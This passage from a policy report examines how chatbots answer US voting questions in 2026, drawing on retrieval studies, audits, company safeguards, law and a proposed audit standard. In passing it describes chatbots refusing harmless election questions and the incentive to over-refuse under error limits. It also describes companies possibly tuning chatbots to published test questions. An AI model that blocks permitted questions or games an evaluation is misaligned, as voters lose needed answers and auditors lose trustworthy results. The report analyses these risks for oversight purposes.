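Snippets may leave out the information voters need even more often than they left out the athletes' clubs. They contained the current club for 72 percent of the athletes but the new wording for only 5 of 62 drug labels, and a voting rule with several exceptions is probably more like a drug label than the name of a club.

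#### When the page is out of date

A chatbot can also read a page correctly and still give a wrong answer because the page is out of date. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy where official guidance had been reversed. The study took questions that a model answered correctly without retrieval, then supplied one outdated document. The document overturned 30 percent of a Llama model's correct answers and 37 percent of a Qwen model's when the models were not told to trust it. When they were told to follow it, those figures rose to 66 and 75 percent. Each comparison used only about 50 questions, but the effect of the instruction is too large to be due to chance. Companies that instruct their chatbots to trust search results may therefore be making outdated pages more harmful.

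In a separate test, the researchers changed only the date of the question, from before the guidance in an old document expired to after, and the models' answers changed little. When the prompt also stated when the old guidance stopped applying, Qwen2.5 72B switched to the new answer in all 50 cases, and Llama 3.1 70B in 47 or 50, depending on the format. If a chatbot stays wrong after the auditor states today's date, the error may therefore still come from mishandling dates. The result also suggests that an old election page marked "replaced on February 6, 2026" would do less harm than one that shows only its original date.

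Retrieving an outdated page can be worse than retrieving nothing relevant. In *HoH* (2025), a test of retrieval with outdated passages, models that received only old information often gave harmful answers with confidence, whereas those that received nothing relevant expressed more uncertainty. Outdated text can also cause errors when the current version is present. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that two Qwen models given the correct update did worse when it came with an outdated statement than when it came with an unrelated one. That test used invented updates that often contradicted familiar facts, which probably made the models more likely to follow the old version. The paper also advises auditors to record whether the search returned the current version, whether it also returned an old one, and which of them the answer followed, and this advice applies more widely.

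### Patterns that recur across companies

In ISD's audit, only about a third of the answers without citations were complete, most likely because the chatbots had skipped the search. Researchers with access to ISD's search logs can check this. Preventing skipped searches would still leave many errors. Walters and colleagues cite a study by Sahil Kale in which four models searched for 87.5 to 93.9 percent of the questions that needed it. If public chatbots search about as often, most of their outdated answers may come after a search.

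Chatbots also repeatedly gave dates from earlier elections, for reasons that can differ. DeepSeek and Claude sometimes gave dates from 2024, which appear on many old pages and in the training data. Such repetition also helps explain why models tend to name former officeholders. But DeepSeek often treated 2025 as the current election year, and Claude did so in three answers. Old pages about the 2024 election are unlikely to have caused that mistake. The models probably had no current date and assumed one near the end of their training. ISD queried both through an API, where the date may have been missing, so the public apps might make this mistake less often. Muse Spark's outdated date for Arizona's primary could instead have come from an old page or old training data.

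Chatbots also repeatedly state conditional rules as if they always applied, which ISD calls "false certainty". Many replies to the Ohio question about a missed address change did this. If a chatbot still omits the conditions when it has the official page, the error comes from how it summarises. The form of the question matters too. Walters and colleagues ended most of their questions with a required answer line that allowed "cannot verify". In a test without search, Luna endorsed false claims 17.5 percentage points less often with this line than when it answered in free prose. Some false certainty may therefore arise because chatbots have no obvious place to express doubt.

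#### Rules that disappear from broader answers

A chatbot can supply a rule when asked about it directly but omit it from answers to broader questions. When asked directly about the identification field on Utah's mail ballots, the models explained in 10 of 12 answers that a verified signature can replace the four digits. They did so in only 4 of 36 answers to broader questions.

The models clearly could supply the rule, but the comparison exaggerates how often they wrongly left it out. The direct question also asked, "What happens if I submit my ballot without it?", which invites an explanation of the fallback. A reply to "Can I vote by mail in Utah?" can reasonably omit that. The 32 broader answers without the fallback also differ in the harm they could do. Of these, 27 didn't mention the digits at all, and a voter would still see the field on the ballot materials. The other five mentioned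 the digits but not the fallback, so a voter who had already mailed a ballot without them might wrongly believe that it wouldn't count.

Pennsylvania's questions show a similar pattern. The question about mistakes on mail ballots was one of the four that models most often got wrong. The same court ruling governs a more direct question, about what happens if the voter forgets to write the date, but that question was not among the four.

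Models also miss an outdated fact more often when it appears alongside other facts. Walters and colleagues gave models short lists in which one line was out of date and asked whether the information was accurate. The models missed the outdated line in 2 percent (GLM-5.3-Flash) to 33 percent (Qwen3-8B) of lists. Repeating the full question after each page the model opened fixed 41 of 157 failures. Long retrieved pages may therefore cause models to overlook details of the question, which would make broad questions harder even when the search succeeds.

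### What the spread between models shows

If every model does badly on a state's questions, the cause may be something they share, such as a lack of current pages, but if only some do badly, the cause is more likely to be the models themselves. ISD uses this reasoning to explain its results for Arizona, Ohio and North Carolina. The scores below include 70 and 83 percent, which are impossible on 15 questions, so they appear to combine English and Spanish, with 30 answers per model in each state.

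| | Highest score | Lowest score | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten states | 86% | 50% | 36 points |
| Arizona | 70% | 47% | 23 points |
| Ohio | 83% | 30% | 53 points |
| North Carolina | 87% | 27% | 60 points |

The usual spread of 36 points makes ISD's explanation more convincing. In Arizona, the highest score was 16 points below normal, while the lowest was close to normal. Missing information would have this effect, because it lowers the scores of models that usually find the information. In Ohio and North Carolina, the highest scores were normal and the lowest were at least 20 points below normal. Complicated rules would produce this pattern if weaker models handled the conditions in those rules badly.

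However, chance could explain much of the difference. With 30 answers per model, the margin of error on a 36-point gap is about 22 points either way. The spreads in Arizona and Ohio fall inside that range, and North Carolina's falls just outside it. ISD also picked out these states after seeing the results for all ten. GPT-5.5 had its lowest score in Arizona, but chance alone would put the lowest of ten scores about 10 points below the model's average.

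The signature deadline is ISD's main evidence that current information about Arizona was hard to find. Gemini avoided the outdated deadline, so the information could be found. Seven of the 12 answers to that question were outdated or inaccurate. The other five were acceptable or incomplete, and at least three of those came from the five models other than Gemini. One question can lower a model's state score by at most 7 points, so the deadline explains less than half of GPT-5.5's shortfall.

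The questions are another possible cause. ISD wrote eight of the 15 separately for each state, and several of Arizona's have two parts, such as what happens if a signature doesn't match and how long the voter has to fix it. A model has more chances to leave something out of a two-part answer, wherever the information is. The language of the question also matters. Muse Spark and DeepSeek scored more than 20 points lower in Spanish, which widens the spread in a combined score. Because ISD asked each question once, a second round might have produced a different ranking within a state.

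Even a real difference between products may come from their search tools rather than their models. Luna opened no page in 53.6 percent of its searches with OpenAI's tool, but in 9.9 percent with the tool that Walters and colleagues built. The models differ too. When they received the same search results, their accuracy on open questions still ranged from 86 to 95 percent. Some facts were also harder for all of them. In that test, 12 of 93 answers (13 percent) were outdated on questions where Luna had earlier given an outdated answer with its own search, compared with 61 of 1,215 (5 percent) on the other questions.

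In the Innovating for the Public Good study, accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of NPR's story. This is compatible with ISD's audit, in which a few questions were very hard, because a chatbot can have a high error rate overall while nearly all chatbots get questions about a few changed laws wrong.

The best test of ISD's explanation would be to give all six models the same official pages and repeat the questions. If information was hard to find in Arizona, nearly every model's score there should rise. If the models differ in how well they handle conditions, the gap in Ohio should remain.

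### Voter guides written with AI

The Washington Post traced some errors in its test to voter guide websites, many of them apparently written with AI. For an address in Burke County, Georgia, ChatGPT gave the wrong congressional district and cited myvotega.com, which placed the county in the same wrong district. The site labels much of its content as AI-generated. Its owner, Kevin Cronin, told the Post that it was "a small beta site" and that he was surprised ChatGPT had cited it. He has since corrected the district. The matching errors are good evidence that the site caused ChatGPT's mistake, though asking the question again after the correction could have strengthened that evidence.

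The role of a larger site, theballotbrief.com, is less clear. Its founder, Ben Torres Ezrick, a former executive at the video platform Rumble, used AI agents to compile profiles of thousands of candidates, which he hoped chatbots would use. Duncan and Schaul (2026) report in *How an obscure website became a force in America's election information machine* that ChatGPT cited the Ballot Brief in 22 percent of its answers and Copilot in 75 percent. They found numerous mistakes on the site, including a profile that merged two California candidates named Robert Garcia and a claim that Senator Jon Husted of Ohio had supported a bill that passed before he took office. Copilot repeated the claim about Husted.

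Ezrick says the site draws on official government sources, voters can enter an address for more complete information, and he doesn't want it to be anyone's only source. He changed how the site works after the Post showed him its findings. In the Husted case, a mistake on the site passed into a chatbot's answer. Citation rates don't show how many other mistakes did, because a chatbot can cite the site for a correct fact and get the congressional district wrong for another reason.

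After the Post told OpenAI about the results, ChatGPT's citations of the Ballot Brief fell to 4 percent in a second round of tests. Comparing ChatGPT's errors before and after the drop would help show how much the site had contributed to them. Claude, by contrast, first relied on established guides from nonprofits, then began linking to the Ballot Brief frequently in the second round. Anthropic did not explain the change.

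Chatbots may use small sites partly because better ones are unavailable to them. Two researchers who had led analytics for Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign found that Ballotpedia, an established election encyclopedia with a team of about 90, had been blocking ChatGPT. Its chief executive, Leslie Graves, blamed faulty security settings and said the block had ended in October. The Post's question may also have favoured voter-guide sites. The Post asked for every race and what the candidates say about the biggest issues, and official ballot lists generally don't cover candidates' positions.

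Estimates of how many cited pages come from AI vary widely. Duncan and Schaul report that Mowafak Allaham, a doctoral researcher at Northwestern University, found 16 percent across politics, health and the environment. The counts in *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) come to about 11 percent of the pages that four chatbots cited on politics, and Copilot accounted for 352 of those 592 pages. *RAG Collapse* (2026), which used a different set of questions, estimates 38.9 percent for ChatGPT in January 2026 and 42.7 percent in June. All these figures depend on AI-detection software, which can be wrong. A page written with AI may also be accurate, so these percentages are not error rates.

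#### Why the mix of sources did not predict accuracy

ISD found no clear relationship between the kinds of sources a model cited and the accuracy of its answers. GPT-5.5 and Gemini were the two most accurate models, but 95 percent of the pages that GPT-5.5 cited were on government sites, compared with 38 percent for Gemini. Gemini also cited about three times as many pages. Muse Spark's answers were inaccurate about as often when they cited social media as when they didn't.

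This finding is compatible with the Post's. ISD compared broad categories of source, whereas the Post traced individual mistakes to specific pages. A bad page can cause a serious error without noticeably changing a model's overall error rate. For example, if a chatbot cites AI-written guides in 5 percent of its answers and copies a mistake from a fifth of those, its overall error rate rises by 1 percentage point. With only six models, a correlation between source mix and accuracy would also have to exceed about 0.8 to be distinguishable from chance, so ISD could easily have missed a moderate one.

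The questions also differed. ISD asked mainly about voting rules, which state offices publish, and 85 percent of the citations went to government sites or civic nonprofits, so AI-written guides could have had little effect on the results. The Post asked which candidates were on the ballot at particular addresses, which requires a chatbot to combine a district map with several lists of candidates.

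A chatbot that uses reliable sources can also answer wrongly because of an error at an earlier step. If it places an address in the wrong district, it will find the wrong candidates even in a perfect guide. In the Post's tests, Claude at first relied on established nonprofit guides, and Amazon says Alexa draws on sources such as the Associated Press and Ballotpedia, yet these two chatbots named the wrong district most often.

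The category "government" also doesn't show whether a page is current or applies to the voter's election. Arizona's permanent code and Maricopa County's 2025 notice are both official, but both give the wrong signature deadline for November 2026. Auditors would learn more by grading each cited page, recording whether it gave the correct answer on the day of the test and whether the chatbot's reply matched the page.

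## What deployers should do and how to check that they do it

A chatbot's deployer, the organisation that offers it to the public, decides whether it answers election questions, which data it uses and how quickly staff correct mistakes. In 2026 several deployers published accounts of their election safeguards, but these accounts give little evidence of how often the resulting answers are right.

### From refusing questions to supplying answers

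In 2024, some companies had their chatbots refuse to answer election questions. Stanusch and colleagues examined the code of Copilot's web page and inferred that Microsoft had added a separate filter in May 2024. The filter stopped replies to election questions regardless of what the model would have written. A company can install such a filter quickly and without data on voting rules, but the filter may block a harmless question about the date of an election.

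Nix reports that by 2026 the largest companies' chatbots, including Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude, had started answering questions about the midterms. Bernard (2026) found in June that Google's default search still left out AI text on elections, while Gemini and AI Mode answered (*How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*). Innovating for the Public Good later collected election answers from AI Overviews, so the omission was either partial or temporary. Bernard also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic count some refusals on political topics as faults in their bias tests, which gives both companies a reason to let their chatbots answer.

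Linking to a trusted site is another long-standing safeguard. In 2024, OpenAI had ChatGPT send US voters to CanIVote.org, run by the National Association of Secretaries of State. Anthropic added a pop-up to Claude that offered TurboVote, and put the model's training cutoff in its system prompt. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes the current banner, which appears when users ask about registration, polling places, election dates or ballots. States United favours such banners because they are separate from the generated text, so they still help when the reply is wrong or the format changes.

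It is unclear how much the links help. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's 2026 statement gives the share of users who follow them. Schaul and Duncan found that chatbots often advised users to check with the state only after hundreds of words of voter guidance that was partly wrong. Jevin West, who co-founded the University of Washington's Center for an Informed Public, told them that disclaimers do little because people don't verify an answer they already have. But he called the separate links below ChatGPT's and Claude's replies a step in the right direction.

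The page a chatbot links to also matters. Before the 2024 election, the New York attorney general's office tested several chatbots. One replied that voters in Kings County (Brooklyn) could vote early at any site in the county, according to *AG Warns Voters of Using AI Chatbots for Election Information*. Most New York counties allow this, but New York City assigns voters to particular sites. A link to a national page would have left a Brooklyn voter several clicks from the right answer.

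Anthropic also tested whether Claude searches the web when it should, using more than 200 questions about the midterms, each in three versions. Opus 4.7 searched for 92 percent of them and Sonnet 4.6 for 95 percent, and Anthropic concludes that users are "consistently routed to up-to-date information". These figures measure only how often Claude searched. ISD's audit two months later included Sonnet 4.6 with search available, and 36 percent of its English answers had a fault. Anthropic also reports scores of 99.8 and 100 percent on a 600-prompt test of whether Claude refuses harmful requests and helps with legitimate ones. The statement gives no accuracy rate for answers about voting.

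Supplying a chatbot with verified data goes further than prompting it to search, because it no longer has to find the right page. Democracy Works compiles voting rules with state and local officials and supplies them to companies' software through its Elections API. Democracy Works' chief executive, Luis Lozada, argues in States United's *What Voters Deserve From AI* (2026) that taking each fact from the jurisdiction responsible for it makes a chatbot less likely to repeat altered or incomplete information from elsewhere. OpenAI announced on October 20, 2026, that ChatGPT was using the data in the United States, across languages and with links to official sources. Anthropic told The Washington Post that it had recently made a similar arrangement for Claude, in addition to the banner.

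These data should help most with deadlines and required steps. OpenAI says they cover registration, deadlines, voting locations and other requirements, but doesn't mention lists of candidates, where States United found the largest gaps. The model can still leave out a condition when it summarises the data. ChatGPT and Claude also share a supplier, so if Democracy Works records a deadline wrongly, both may repeat it, and a voter who compares the two will take their agreement as confirmation.

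A Google spokesperson told the Post that the company's systems "automatically corroborate generated claims against trusted data sources". Such a check could catch a reply that describes a nonexistent Senate race. It is less useful when the system has already placed an address in the wrong district, because the candidates' names will be correct for that district. But it should have caught AI Mode's claim that the retiring Steny Hoyer had a Republican opponent, so either the check missed the claim or its data were out of date.

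### What the companies replied

The Post asked the companies about its results. NPR asked them about the results of the Innovating for the Public Good study, which it covered in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). The replies to NPR below come from Bot Mutiny's summary.

| Company | Safeguards for voting answers | Reply to the audits |
|---|---|---|
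| OpenAI | Democracy Works data, web search, official links | Told the Post that it fixes problems once it knows of them; disputed parts of the findings NPR reported |
| Anthropic | TurboVote banner, web search, Democracy Works data | Told the Post that it had tested its models and strengthened safeguards; disputed parts of the findings NPR reported |
| Google | Checks claims against trusted data | Described this check to the Post |
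| Microsoft | Earlier partnerships to show reliable election sources in Bing | Told the Post that it was looking into the results; gave NPR a general statement |
| Amazon | Sources such as the Associated Press and Ballotpedia | Found the cause of the errors and paused Alexa's voter guides |
| Perplexity | An election hub from 2024, inactive by June 2026 | Declined to comment to the Post |
| Meta | None for Meta AI in its 2026 election statement | Gave NPR a general statement |
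| xAI, now part of SpaceX | No clear election policy as of June 2026 | Did not respond to the Post or NPR |

Amazon's reply is the most concrete because it reports a cause and a change. A company that disputes an audit could do more by publishing the answers it considers correct, with the official source for each.

### Which errors came after the safeguards

Companies can fairly object when an audit tests a product that they have since changed. The dates show where that objection applies:

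| Audit | Date of answers | Relation to the safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| States United | September 2025 to February 2026 | Before OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2026 announcements |
| ISD | June 2026 | After Anthropic's April announcement, but before the Democracy Works data went live in ChatGPT; mostly through APIs, which don't show banners |
| Innovating for the Public Good | October sample, from a collection that ended on October 20 | Ended on the day OpenAI announced that the data were live |
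| The Washington Post | Published in late October 2026 | Reported errors after both companies had announced partnerships with Democracy Works |

ISD acknowledges that its results may not fully reflect the partnerships. ChatGPT's 10% error rate on voting questions in October may not reflect them either, unless the new data was in use well before the announcement. The Post accurately writes that the partnerships did not prevent significant errors, but it asked the chatbots for races and candidates at particular addresses, which the new data may not cover.

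None of the four audits can therefore show how much the Democracy Works data helped. OpenAI could find out by asking the same few hundred questions about deadlines and required steps with the data switched on and off. An outside auditor could estimate the effect by asking both the app and the API the same questions before and after such a launch. If only the app improved, the data would be the likely reason.

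### How fast a company corrects an error

A chatbot that gives a wrong deadline for an hour does less harm than one that gives it for a week. The error rate on the day of a test doesn't capture this difference, so testers should also measure how quickly deployers correct errors.

In the best-documented case, people began sharing a false answer from Grok within hours of President Joe Biden's withdrawal from the presidential race on July 21, 2024. According to the answer, the "ballot deadline" had passed in nine states, but all nine could still change the candidates for president and vice-president. The chief election officials of Minnesota, Michigan, New Mexico, Pennsylvania and Washington sent Elon Musk a letter about it on August 5 (Minnesota Secretary of State, 2024). Grok carried a disclaimer and was available only to paying subscribers of his platform X, but the officials wrote that posts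 of the answer reached millions of people and that Grok kept giving the false answer until July 31.

The officials accepted that chatbots make mistakes. They asked X to send users with election questions to CanIVote.org, as OpenAI already did. *Elon Musk's X changes Grok chatbot* (Fernando, 2024) reported on August 26 that Grok now displayed a line above its election answers directing users to Vote.gov, a federal site. The officials welcomed the change and called both sites trustworthy. The correction had taken ten days, and the referral may have taken as long as five weeks.

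Grok's mistake concerned the parties' deadline for naming candidates, so it would not have made a voter miss a deadline unless the voter misread it. The same delay in correcting a wrong registration deadline could do much more harm. If the real deadline were October 5 and a chatbot gave a later date from October 1 until it was corrected on October 10, voters who relied on it could miss the deadline before the correction. Correcting the chatbot also wouldn't change screenshots that people had already shared.

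A company can also switch off a feature before it has fixed the underlying problem, as Amazon did when it paused Alexa's voter guides in October 2026. This was a sensible first step given Alexa+'s results in the Post's test. But a pause with no end date amounts to a refusal to answer, so a deployer that pauses a feature should announce when the pause will end, send users to an official lookup tool, and publish a new test before it switches the feature back on.

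Amazon and OpenAI appeared to change how their chatbots handled voter guides after the Post contacted them. A county clerk who notices a wrong deadline has less influence than a national newspaper, so ISD asks developers to set up clearer channels for officials and researchers to report errors.

### What the recommendations ask for

The recommendations differ most on what a chatbot should do when its evidence is poor. Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Polistemics*, want a chatbot to represent the evidence faithfully, avoid steering the user, and sound only as certain as the evidence allows. They tested three models on parties' positions in the German and Dutch elections of 2025. They gave each model a passage about a party's position, then removed the passage, made it vague or paired it with a contradictory one.

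When the passage was removed, GPT-5.4 always declined to give a position. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash usually acknowledged that the evidence was missing, but often answered anyway from their training. In the German test, 93 percent of these answers from Claude and 79 percent of those from Qwen matched the party's real position. Peters and colleagues still count them as failures, which is the right standard for voting deadlines because seven wrong answers in 100 would be too many. The models' training also ended close to the elections in question, an advantage they would not have for a rule that changed last month.

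The models did worst when passages contradicted each other. In the German test, GPT-5.4 and Qwen often adopted whichever passage came first. A similar problem arises when a chatbot retrieves an old and a new election page. The exact scores are uncertain because language models did all the grading without human validation. But a preference for the first passage would be easy to test with conflicting passages about voting rules.

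ISD wants chatbots to keep answering but to tell users when a rule is conditional, has changed recently or varies by place. States United considers the referral the most important measure of whether a reply serves a voter. The BBC and EBU's toolkit for news answers covers accuracy, sources, context and the separation of fact from opinion. It suits questions about politics better than questions about deadlines, where the date and its source matter most.

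Deployers can combine these approaches. If a current official source supports an answer, the chatbot should give the answer with any conditions that apply and a link. Otherwise, it should give only the link. States United also wants chatbots to rank government pages above Wikipedia and news stories. That makes sense for candidate filings, but ISD found no clear relationship between a model's mix of sources and its accuracy, so a high share of government links doesn't guarantee accurate answers.

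The recommendations also differ on partnerships. States United wants companies to connect their chatbots to official filing records in real time. ISD warns that companies tend to form partnerships before national elections, which leaves primaries, local contests and off-year elections without the same protection. Perplexity's hub, for example, launched in November 2024 with data from the Associated Press and Democracy Works, but Bernard found it inactive during the 2026 primaries.

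ISD asks election offices to remove or archive old pages and to test chatbots regularly, and States United asks them to organise their sites so that software can read them. States United also suggests that offices seek more news coverage of voting rules, but says it has not tested whether this would improve chatbots' answers.

### Legal duties and voluntary promises

As of December 2026, neither EU law nor US federal law sets a maximum error rate for chatbots' answers about voting. The EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to regulating these answers. Its strictest duties apply to online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Their operators must assess risks to elections, take reasonable steps to reduce them, and pay for an independent audit every year. The Commission can fine a company up to 6 percent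 of its worldwide turnover.

The Commission designated Google Search and Bing in 2023, so these duties cover AI features that are part of either service. It is less clear how they apply to a standalone chatbot because, as Stanusch and colleagues point out, the act's rules on content moderation concern material from users, whereas a chatbot's reply comes from the company's own system. Even after a service passes 45 million users, the strictest duties begin only four months after the Commission notifies the company of its designation.

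In its 2024 election guidelines, the Commission explains how designated services can meet these duties. It recommends that generative AI rely on official election information where possible, warn users that it may make errors, and be tested for accuracy on election questions. The guidelines are not binding, but a company that ignores them may have to show that its own measures work.

Peters and colleagues also cite the EU's AI Act, which lists high-risk uses of AI in its Annex III. The entry on elections covers systems intended to influence an election's outcome or how people vote, so it probably doesn't cover a general chatbot that explains how to register. The duties for high-risk systems were originally due to start on August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them, to December 2027 at the latest. The act separately requires chatbots to make clear that they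 are AI, but this doesn't make the election deadlines they give more accurate.

According to ISD, companies' transparency about election reliability is voluntary in the United States. Recent state laws on advanced AI, such as California's SB 53, focus on catastrophic risks. Laws against deceiving voters generally require intent, so they are poorly suited to a chatbot's accidental errors. OpenAI supports two federal bills on AI and elections, but neither would require a chatbot to give the right registration deadline. One would ban certain deceptive AI content about federal candidates, and the other would produce voluntary guidelines for election offices.

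In the United States, the banners, data partnerships and claim checks are promises that a company can end when it likes. Outsiders can check a promise only if it is specific. Anyone can test whether ChatGPT links to an official source, as OpenAI has promised, but Microsoft's commitment to "accurate, high authority election information" includes no number or date to test.

### A standard that outsiders can check

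Peters and colleagues observe that no standardised audit exists. The standard below combines the recommendations in a form that an outside group could test. The numerical limits, correction times and retesting rules are this report's own proposals, not legal requirements.

| Part | What the deployer must do | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Dated public test | Test the public app on its default settings before each election, and publish the date, version, questions, replies, reference answers and grades | Own proposal, building on ISD's call for independent evaluation |
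| Misleading errors | Show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 percent of answers contain one | Own proposal |
| Non-answers | Keep them to 5 percent of questions that have a settled answer | Own proposal |
| Languages | Meet the same limits separately in each language the app offers | ISD asks for equal completeness; the limits are new |
| Referral | Link to the responsible election office in every reply about voting, including refusals | Adapted from States United |
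| Correction | Correct a misleading error within 24 hours of a report and any other error within seven days | Own proposal |
| Retesting | Repeat the full test after a change of model or search system, and the affected questions within a day of a rule change | Own proposal |

The 1 percent limit determines the size of the test. By the rule of three, about 300 independent answers without a misleading error are enough to show a rate below 1 percent. A test that allows a few errors has to be larger:

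| Misleading errors allowed | Answers needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 3 | 773 |

The auditor should choose a row before the test starts. Otherwise a deployer that failed could keep adding questions until it passed. The larger tests cost more but are less likely to fail a good chatbot. A chatbot with a true error rate of 0.2 percent would pass the 299-answer test only 55 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent for the 773-answer test.

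The answers must also concern different facts. Six rules in each of 50 states would make 300 questions, but if answers about the same state had a correlation of 0.05, about 375 would be needed. Only replies that give the fact count towards the total, so a chatbot can't reach it by refusing to answer.

Deployers should test each language separately because a combined result can hide a serious problem in one of them. If a tenth of the answers are in Spanish and 5 percent of those contain misleading errors, those errors add only half a percentage point to the overall rate. Deployers should also check in each language whether answers direct users to official sources. When ISD asked leading questions about election controversies, 81 percent of English replies did so, but only 69 percent of Spanish ones did.

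A referral counts as an answer if the chatbot lacks information only the voter can supply, such as an address. A reply that explains an unresolved court case and advises the voter to act by the earlier date also counts as an answer. Other refusals count as non-answers, even if they include a link.

Correction time runs from when someone sends the deployer the wrong reply and the official source that contradicts it until 20 new chats produce no repeat of the error. If the chatbot still gave the wrong answer one time in five, it would pass this check only about 1 percent of the time. A deployer that can't fix the answer within a day can replace it with a referral, which counts as a non-answer until the answer is fixed.

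The standard should also apply to small deployers, such as a county with a chatbot on its website. At the highest average price in ISD's audit, 17.5 cents an answer, 300 replies would cost about $53. Grading them would cost more, because at five minutes each it would take 25 hours, plus the time to write the reference answers. A county could limit the questions to its own rules, but it might not find 300 different facts to ask about, and the result would then be less precise.

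### Objections to the standard

A strict limit on errors gives companies a reason to refuse difficult questions, and a voter who gets no answer may also lose their vote. The limit on non-answers reduces this incentive, but the two limits can conflict. If a county has published nothing about a new rule, an honest chatbot may have to refuse. The 5 percent limit on non-answers allows 15 such cases in 300 questions. Current products appear to refuse more often, since the non-answer rate in the Innovating for the Public Good study was 14 percent even in English.

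Any threshold is partly arbitrary, and 1 percent is not obviously safe. Pew's survey suggests that eight or nine million US adults looked for practical voting information from chatbots in 2026. If each received one answer, a 1 percent rate would mean 80,000 to 90,000 misleading errors, though some of these people would notice the error or check elsewhere. The 5.9 percent rate in the October sample would mean about 500,000. A limit of 0.1 percent would protect more people, but showing that a chatbot meets it would take about 3,000 answers in each language without a misleading error. One percent is a compromise between the harm to voters and the cost of the test. If deployers publish the counts, readers can apply a stricter limit.

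A chatbot may give a wrong answer by repeating outdated information from an election office's site. The reply is still wrong under the standard, but the published results should identify these cases separately. The deployer can correct the answer without waiting for the office to update its page. A referral is also safer if it includes the office's phone number, since the staff may know about a change that the site doesn't show.

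Companies may also tune their chatbots to a known test. This would help voters if a company obtained correct rules for all 50 states in order to pass, but the company might fix only its answers to the published questions. To guard against this, an auditor can publish half the questions in advance, keep the other half secret until the test is over, and use ordinary accounts that the company can't recognise. Suppose a chatbot makes no misleading errors on 300 published questions but 12 on 300 hidden ones of similar difficulty. Its result on the published questions then overstates how reliably it will answer voters, so the hidden questions should decide whether it passes.
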